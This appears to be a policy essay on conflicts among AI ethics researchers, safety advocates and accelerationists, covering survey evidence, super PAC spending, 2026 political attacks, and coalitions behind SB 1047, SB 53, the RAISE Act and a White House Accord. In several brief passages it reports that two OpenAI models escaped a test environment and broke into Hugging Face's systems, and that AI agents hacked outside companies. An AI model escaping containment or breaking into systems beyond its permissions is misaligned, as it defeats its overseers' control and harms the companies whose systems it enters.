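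Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction charge is right, it should also have made them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how those concerns differed from the control group's. The p-values account for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

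| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases, although only one is statistically clear. The sixth is a drop of 0.42 points in May, which just misses the usual threshold for significance. A drop is what we would expect if the distraction charge were right, but there was no such drop in the larger June study. The June participants were all American, so a distraction effect among Britons is still possible, but one result among so many tests is weak evidence for it.

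People were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. Whatever they had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely. In an earlier experiment that Häggström cites, Friedrich found that reading about AI safety increased support for tackling problems in AI ethics.

For public concern, the charge looks wrong, at least in the short term. But the experiments measured reactions to five headlines right after people had read them, not the effect of years of news coverage. People can also rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, whereas foundations and legislators have to divide limited money and time between them. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as denying only that discussion of long-term risks comes "automatically" at the expense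 of present ones.

The ethics side's best reply is that a focus on future AI can divert legislation and talent from present harms in ways that a survey of public opinion would not detect. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, objects in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the pause letter distracts from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She never claimed that it would make people forget about bias. Voters can remain worried about discrimination while a legislature devotes its only AI bill of the year to systems that don't exist yet. Companies might welcome that outcome, because rules for future systems cost them less than liability for the ones they are selling. Talented graduates might also choose a well-paid safety fellowship over a job auditing welfare software.

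Whether more money and attention for AI safety leaves less for AI ethics depends on whether the total is fixed. Häggström points out that warnings about extinction could increase the total that society devotes to AI's dangers. Suppose safety receives 40 units of funding and ethics 60, and the warnings raise safety's funding to 60. Ethics then falls to 40 if the total stays at 100, but rises to 70 if the total grows to 130.

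The limited evidence on funding favours the second possibility. Grunewald tracked several indicators of attention and funding for AI ethics after the alarm about extinction in spring 2023, and most rose over the rest of the year. In August the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after a grant of $1 million over three years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But ChatGPT had made every aspect of AI more prominent, so ethics organizations might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

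The evidence on officials' time is thinner and mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk concerned dangers related to extinction, and one concerned threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers explained that other national and international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords, by contrast, called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Some legislators had evidently taken up the ethics side's warning.

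The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, once worried that talk of existential risk would distract from AI's present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's study appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong and had concluded so more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither feared effect had occurred. In his view, the two camps had often benefited from each other's efforts in Washington, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

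## What drives the fight between accelerationists and safety advocates?

Unlike safety researchers and ethics researchers, accelerationists and safety advocates want opposite policies, and each side thinks the other's policy could cause a great many deaths. Since 2025 they have also fought through election funds and the White House, where people can gain money or votes by attacking an opponent, even if they don't believe what they say.

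### The moral case on each side

In October 2023, Marc Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the best-known version of the accelerationists' argument that delay causes deaths. Farrell writes in *The Singularity is Nigh!* that the manifesto treats slowing AI as tantamount to "murder". Andreessen also lists "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he describes as a long campaign against technology and life, so he condemns safety advocates and ethics researchers together.

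Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who started e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, has likewise said that "deceleration is the real killer". Émile Torres, who opposes both camps, quotes him in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

Accelerationists also argue that concentrated power is dangerous. They would rather see advanced AI released openly than controlled by governments, so that many good systems can oppose a dangerous one. Torres points out that most accelerationists are libertarians who would prefer the free market even if AI did threaten human survival. Proof of that threat might therefore not change which policies they support.

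Safety advocates argue that a company that builds an AI system nobody can control risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. A surgeon has to ask the patient before a risky operation, but AI companies haven't asked the public. On this view, taking the risk is wrong even if it turns out well.

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely catastrophe is. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a one-year delay would give researchers time to make extinction less likely. On average, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000 (1 million divided by the roughly 8 billion people alive). Someone who thinks the delay would cut the chance from 10% to 9% expects it to save 80 million people. Verdon, who puts the chance at "zero or near zero", would expect it to save almost nobody and lead to a million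 deaths.

The two sides can therefore accuse each other of mass killing while placing the same value on human life. Torres calls their quarrel a family dispute, and Verdon has said that effective altruism and e/acc agree on quite a few things.

The arithmetic leaves out consent. A safety advocate can think developers have no right to gamble with other people's lives, even at good odds. An accelerationist can reply that patients who die waiting for a cure never consented to the delay. Someone who holds either view as a moral conviction will find it hard to compromise, because a shorter pause still means some needless deaths and a slower race still means some gambling.

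Accusations this grave may also encourage violence. According to *AI populism's warning shots*, a 20-year-old who threw a Molotov cocktail in an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that AI executives were "gambling with your future". The essay leaves open what motivated the attack.

### The OpenAI board crisis

Many people first heard of the two camps in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and he returned within a week. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, whom commentators associated with effective altruism, lost their seats on the board. News coverage presented the affair as a victory for accelerationists over "doomers".

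That story is probably too simple. Altman had called for government regulation, so Torres places him partly in the safety camp, and Farrell mentions reported clashes over money and power as well as risk. But the story made the two camps widely known as enemies. Some effective altruists feared it would hurt their reputation as much as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's best-known supporter before he was convicted of fraud.

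### Election money

In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is an American political fund that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group had $100 million to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the AI industry.

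Four people gave nearly all of the main fund's money. The fund had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman had given almost all the rest.

Money in the wider network is harder to trace. NOTUS reports that the network claims to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while Molly White's project Citation Needed counts $80.8 million in donations to the network's super PACs. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes an Intercept investigation that found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks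 disclosure rules.

Leading the Future's main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI law and was running for Congress. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

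AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats during the 2026 campaign, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, whichever side the money came from. One of these PACs, Leading the Future, was already having trouble before election day. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it received no new donations in the third quarter. The investor Ron Conway regretted contributing, and Brockman pulled a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested. Hashim and Irwin aren't neutral, since their publication's reporting reportedly helped provoke those protests.

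### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He feared that AI would soon improve itself and become able to "hack anything", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). By the next day, the announcement had more than 115 million views.

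Several leaders of AI companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, also called for slower development that month, after AI agents hacked outside companies. The Trump administration responded by attacking those giving the warnings. On September 14 President Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026) adds in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian".

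A memo then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The memo accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over living ones. It names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built their network. Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

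The memo mostly gives conservatives reasons to see safety advocates as alien and immoral, which is closer to affective polarization than to an argument about risk. Those reasons don't bear on whether people can control advanced AI, since someone who is wrong about shrimp could still be right about AI.

### Who was attacking safety advocates?

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that scrutinizes AI companies, tried to find out who was spreading attacks on AI safety. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticized METR, an organization that tests AI models, or claimed that existing liability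 law made new rules unnecessary.

All nine existed before Coxon's resignation and surged immediately after it. Johnston traced much of the activity to overlapping accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. They included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

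The surge alone is weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's announcement was among the most widely read posts of the year, so thousands of people who had never spoken to one another could have responded to it in the same week. Searching for particular attacks also tends to overrepresent professional advocates, because they post more than other people do. The ties between the accounts are better evidence, because they show that many of the loudest critics had a financial or political interest in the outcome, though they don't show that anyone paid for particular posts.

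Johnston also takes a side. Months earlier, he had published *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile survey of 18 of the firm's investments. He concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism too.

People on the other side believe that they, too, are facing a paid campaign. David Sacks, a co-host of *All-In* who formerly ran AI policy for Trump, says that organizations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would handicap the United States against its competitors. He and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already suggested in October 2025 that some safety groups were acting in their own interests or for billionaires behind the scenes. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups called these allegations an attempt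 to intimidate them.

### Conviction, money or party?

Jacob Coxon is the clearest case of sincere conviction. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Even the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a harsh critic, grants in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

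Accelerationists who have made a comparable sacrifice are harder to find, but that doesn't show that accelerationists are insincere. Andreessen's beliefs and investments both favour faster AI, so he would probably act much the same whether or not he believed his manifesto. The critics without industry ties are better evidence of conviction, since they attacked safety advocates with no obvious financial reason to do so. People can also come to believe sincerely in whatever pays them, so a financial interest doesn't rule out conviction.

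Some of Leading the Future's spending looks more like an attempt to gain influence than a moral crusade. According to Hashim and Irwin, it gave $200,000 in support of Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. That is easier to explain as an effort to win influence in Congress than as the choice of people who think slowing AI is murder. The Intercept's investigation found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. This also fits the pursuit of influence, since a candidate in a safe seat will almost certainly take office.

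In 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz said they would support any candidate who backed their agenda for small technology companies. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that they really wanted access and power, and that Trump's later treatment of AI exposed this. The article is an opinion piece by a critic, but it looks at the right evidence, which is how donors act when they disagree with a politician's policy but want to keep his friendship.

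Commercial interest can't fully explain the fight, because people with similar interests took opposite sides. Brockman funded Leading the Future, but some of his OpenAI colleagues, who also stood to gain from the company's success, protested against it and donated to its opponents.

Party loyalty explains the tone of the September attacks better than it explains the dispute itself. A 2024 survey found that about 70% of effective altruists lean left, which makes them a convenient target for a Republican administration. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as culture-war rhetoric meant to discredit worries about AI before they turn into laws. The administration also acted out of fear that a slowdown would help China and hurt the stock market.

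Andreessen was already accusing his opponents of murder in 2023, two years before the super PACs and three years before the White House joined the fight. Both super PAC networks run one arm for each party. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". Some of Trump's own supporters oppose the AI industry on moral grounds. One prominent figure in his movement told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the industry's work is among "the most blasphemous endeavors".

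Most plausibly, a real moral disagreement came first, and companies and politicians later found it useful. No one knows how much of the present hostility would remain without their involvement.

### Who pays for safety advocacy?

Safety groups have rich backers too. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker. The same nonprofit received another $30 million from undisclosed sources. Safety advocates who object to Leading the Future's hidden donors should object to these as well.

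Anthropic could profit from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, as accelerationists allege. But its position has also hurt the company. The White House turned on it while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Curi and Caputo describe as worrying for investors. That is some evidence against the theory that its warnings are a sales technique, although Anthropic may simply have misjudged the politics.

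Philanthropy can also distort judgement, though less obviously. A researcher who depends on a donor worried about extinction has a reason to keep finding the danger serious, even if the donor never asks for that result. The leading safety funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded the industry. Scribner notes that it reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, under its former name, so safety money helped to build one of the companies that Coxon accuses of gambling with lives.

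Goertzel complains that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist network before he joined either company, and that the network helped orchestrate his resignation for the media. If so, the public mistook a planned campaign for one man's change of heart. That would still be little evidence about whether Coxon believed what he wrote, since a paid advertisement for accelerationism may also express what its writers believe.

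### How to tell the motives apart

The three explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change. The table shows, for each one, what to expect of a critic of AI safety whose hostility comes mainly from that source.

| What changes | Sincere conviction | Commercial interest | Party loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic's funding stops | The attacks continue | The attacks die down | The attacks continue while the party wants them |
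| A bill exempts the critic's company | The critic still opposes it | Opposition weakens | It depends on who sponsors the bill |
| Party leaders endorse safety rules | The critic still opposes them | The critic opposes them if they cost money | Opposition weakens |

A version of the first test has already occurred, but it settles little because Leading the Future, which reported no new donations in the quarter when the attacks surged, still had more than $20 million to spend. Researchers could learn more by repeating Johnston's analysis on posts that supported Coxon. If those posts came from an equally tight group of funded accounts, the pattern would be normal for online political campaigning, not specific to the AI industry. Contracts, payment records or shared drafts would be better evidence of coordination than post counts. Researchers can apply the same tests to safety advocates, for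 example by checking whether Anthropic still supports a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals.

The answer matters because each motive calls for a different response. A sincere accelerationist might change position after seeing new evidence about the danger, or at least think better of safety advocates after talking to them. A communications firm hired to discredit them will do neither. Its clients might accept a single national law or lower compliance costs for small companies, and disclosure rules would at least show the public who was paying. But a sincere accelerationist who thinks regulation kills people could see such a bargain as a bribe, as the moral absolutists in the Israeli–Palestinian experiments saw material offers.

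Opponents who act from party loyalty may be more flexible than they sound. In October 2026, a month after Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, the president's new AI task force commissioned a report on the risks of AI, including the difficulty of controlling it. Hashim and Irwin report that the task force assigned Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.

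## When have the factions worked together on AI policy?

People who accuse one another of greed, fanaticism or recklessness have still backed the same AI measures several times since 2024. Some of these coalitions succeeded and others failed. How much a measure would have cost AI companies explains the difference better than the level of hostility does.

### California's two bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have needed a way to switch off models under their control and would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if those models caused harm. The bill covered only the largest models, such as those that cost more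 than $100 million to train.

Safety advocates won allies partly by bargaining. According to *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account on Astral Codex Ten, another group wanted the state to help people build AI models without relying on venture capital, and the two groups' demands ended up in a single bill. By September 2024 the bill's supporters included Elon Musk, social justice groups and the service workers' union SEIU, as *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) reports. Its opponents were just as mixed, and included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, the progressive congressman Ro Khanna, Marc Andreessen and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a legislative tally that Pluribus News cites.

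Each side questioned the other's motives. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute argued in Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) that AI companies "just don't want to face that accountability". Fortune (2024) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things". The Economist called belief in a possible catastrophe "quasi-religious", according to *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*.

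The politicians who opposed the bill were more polite. Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reports. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as those the bill covered, so it could give people a false sense of security. Neither Pelosi nor Newsom accused the bill's supporters of bad faith.

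Commercial interests are an obvious alternative explanation. In Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), opponents of SB 1047 argue that the cost of complying would cripple startups and damage the state's economy, while supporters reply that the bill exempted the vast majority of startups. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* traces some of the opponents' arguments from Andreessen Horowitz, a lead investor in Li's startup, to Li, then to members of Congress and then to Pelosi. People also repeat arguments because they find them convincing, so the spread of these arguments doesn't prove that lobbying changed anyone's mind.

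A year later Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require them to be able to switch off their models, and it doesn't make them liable for catastrophes. Legislators had also weakened the bill with amendments that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed protection for contractors who report problems, and kept companies' risk assessments of their internal models out of public view. Labour organizations, safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill, while business groups still opposed it. The law took effect in January 2026.

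The two bills are useful to compare because they had the same author and went to the same governor exactly a year apart. Relations between the factions had not improved in the meantime. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman had launched their super PAC that August. The same month, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, in connection with OpenAI's lawsuit against Musk. Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin, who had worked on both bills, called the subpoena intimidation.

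SB 53 also applies only to very large models, so Newsom's stated objection to the vetoed bill can't explain the different result either. He may have minded this less because SB 53's duties were lighter. After the veto, he also asked Li and other experts for advice, and their report recommended more transparency, which made a narrower law easier for him to support politically.

Newsom had already shown that he would sign narrower AI laws. In the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, he signed two bills restricting digital copies of performers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for all three bills.

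### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after the sponsors agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The agreement removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

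Safety groups supported the act throughout, while much of the technology industry lobbied against it. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended law, though both still wanted a federal one. By then Leading the Future had chosen Bores, an author of the act, as its first target, so OpenAI's president was funding a campaign against him while the company publicly supported the law.

Intense hostility in New York didn't stop the law, but it may have helped weaken it, since politicians had seen what could happen to a legislator who angered the industry. Ordinary lobbying over costs could also have produced the amendments, and Hochul had a model in California's law, which companies were already preparing to follow.

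### The campaign against a federal moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The clause's supporters, who included large technology companies and investors, argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

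Safety groups, civil rights organizations, unions, child-safety campaigners and musicians all opposed the moratorium. So did 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was on the same side as progressive Democrats.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, nearly broke up this alliance. She agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and performers. She soon withdrew from the deal, warning that the clause could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

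The public argument was heavily moral, and Blackburn's accusation was about as harsh as anything in the fight over SB 1047. But she aimed it at the technology industry, which was outside the coalition. Her words gave parents, musicians and Republicans a common grievance and gave the moratorium's other opponents no reason to take offence.

Fewer senators were committed to state AI laws than the vote suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the clause. The clause would also have overridden laws in many senators' own states, which gave them a reason to oppose it that had little to do with AI. Tennessee, for instance, had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

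Republican leaders tried and failed to revive the idea in a defence bill later that year. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Two statements and an employees' letter

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. So did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

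The statement was very short, and its introduction listed many reasons for concern, including human extinction and the loss of jobs, civil liberties and dignity. Signatories could therefore support the ban without agreeing on why they wanted it. The statement didn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing or commit anyone to anything. The United States has not adopted such a ban.

In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies signed a much more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

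Laura Weidinger of Google, known for research on the ethical and social risks of language models, also signed. She objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that AI would serve the public interest. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". These comments appeared as personal views, separate from the shared statement, so people with different moral reasons could sign the same request without endorsing one another's.

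The signatories' employers were still in conflict. Willison notes that Anthropic was insisting in the same weeks that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But their employees had just gained a common concern when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the breach appears to have caused alarm across the industry.

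Employees also had a practical reason to go to the government, which could check that every company followed the same rules. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

The government's response over the next two months was limited. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Several company leaders endorsed the employees' idea that month, as Johnston records, even as the attacks on safety advocates increased.

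A letter from earlier in 2026 also united employees of rival companies, this time against the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of AI, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the employees' complaint that officials were trying "to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The employees wanted each side to know where the other stood. OpenAI later agreed to a Pentagon contract despite the letter.

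### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The companies promised to set up internal safety controls, have independent auditors assess them, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Musk signed for SpaceX, Amodei for Anthropic and Brockman for OpenAI, alongside the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Brockman and Anthropic had been funding opposing sides in the congressional elections.

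Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea for the AI industry pledge after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and circulated a draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported his role. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the pledge.

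The Accord's wording allowed both supporters and opponents of regulation to accept it. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but doesn't promise to do so. Supporters could see it as a first step towards a law, while opponents could see it as a reason not to pass one. Amodei called it only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

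The Accord came three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and fifteen days after Trump called fears of AI a hoax, so hostility does not always prevent cooperation. Hostility also doesn't predict who refused to join. Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman", signed, while Microsoft and Amazon stayed out.

But the Accord asked for very little. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it sets no consequences for companies that ignore it. Rugaber and colleagues note that some companies were already taking some of the steps it requested or had promised to. Wheeler's *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

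The Accord required hardly any trust, unlike an agreement to slow down. If Meta hires a lenient auditor, Anthropic loses little by hiring a strict one. So hostility could still block a slowdown, even though it didn't block the Accord.

The White House's attacks may have made Anthropic more willing to sign, because refusing a safety agreement with the president would have prolonged a quarrel that was already bad for its share sale. If so, the Accord is weak evidence on whether hostile parties can cooperate when neither has power over the other.

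Most people in the factions did not take part in the Accord either. The signatories were the president and six company leaders, with no safety group, union or ethics organization among them. Some outside critics responded in moral terms, as in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Others argued that only regulation and legal liability would protect the public. Meanwhile, some safety advocates were backing Team Human, a new campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes both the campaign and the Accord.

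The companies have since agreed to a schedule, which the White House announced on December 3. Each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), as happened at Hugging Face.

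These dates make the Accord easier to check, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. The Accord will face a harder test if an auditor finds a serious problem in a model that a company is about to release.

### What brought the coalitions together?

The table compares the main cases. The costs are rough judgements about what each measure would have required of AI companies.

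| Case | Unlikely allies | Cost to AI companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Musk and labour unions | High | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Campaign against the moratorium | Bannon and progressive Democrats | Depends on later state laws | Senate removed the clause in July 2025 |
| SB 53 | Anthropic and labour organizations | Low | In force since January 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement | Beck and Rice | Very high if adopted | No US ban |
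| RAISE Act | OpenAI and safety groups, after amendments | Low after amendments | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Senior scientists at rival companies | Low for now | Limited government response by late September 2026 |
| White House Accord | Brockman and Amodei | Low | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 |

Seven well-known American cases can't establish what makes coalitions succeed. They exclude alliances that never formed, where hostility might have done the most damage. Nobody has measured how moralized each debate was. The cases also influenced one another. Wiener wrote SB 53 after learning from the veto of SB 1047, and New York then copied much of SB 53.

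Narrow demands became law more often than broad ones, but they didn't always attract more varied supporters. SB 1047 had one of the most varied coalitions, partly because its backers combined two sets of demands. Narrowing the demands seems to have helped mainly by reducing opposition. SB 53 kept much of SB 1047's support while giving Newsom and some of the companies less to object to.

Demands to block something can attract very varied supporters because they don't have to agree on an alternative. Opponents of the moratorium could hope for different state laws, on discrimination, catastrophes or children's use of chatbots, but the same coalition would probably have split over the text of a federal AI law. The superintelligence statement was also a demand to block something, but carrying it out would have required governments to decide what counts as superintelligence and how to inspect the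 companies building it.

A shared opponent seems to matter more than mutual regard. Bannon and progressive Democrats both opposed the moratorium, and there is no sign that they came to like each other. But factions can cooperate without a shared opponent, and having one does not guarantee that they will. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had no common enemy and were responding to a shared danger. In 2023, safety advocates and ethics researchers both distrusted the companies racing to build AI, but Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper still rejected the pause letter.

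That letter is still the clearest case of moral objections helping to keep potential allies out. In the later cases, it is hard to find anyone who would have joined if the language had been gentler. Tan mocked effective altruists, but Y Combinator, as a startup investor, had other reasons to oppose SB 1047. Newsom and Pelosi gave practical objections, though these may not have been their real ones.

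The target of an accusation may matter more than its harshness. Blackburn condemned technology companies, which her allies already opposed. Calvin morally criticized Newsom, the one person whose signature the sponsors of SB 1047 would need the following year. His statement, which the California State Senate published with the sponsors' reactions to the veto, called the decision a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Newsom still signed SB 53, so one harsh statement evidently didn't end the relationship, at least when the next request was easier to grant.

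## Can moral confrontation help a cause?

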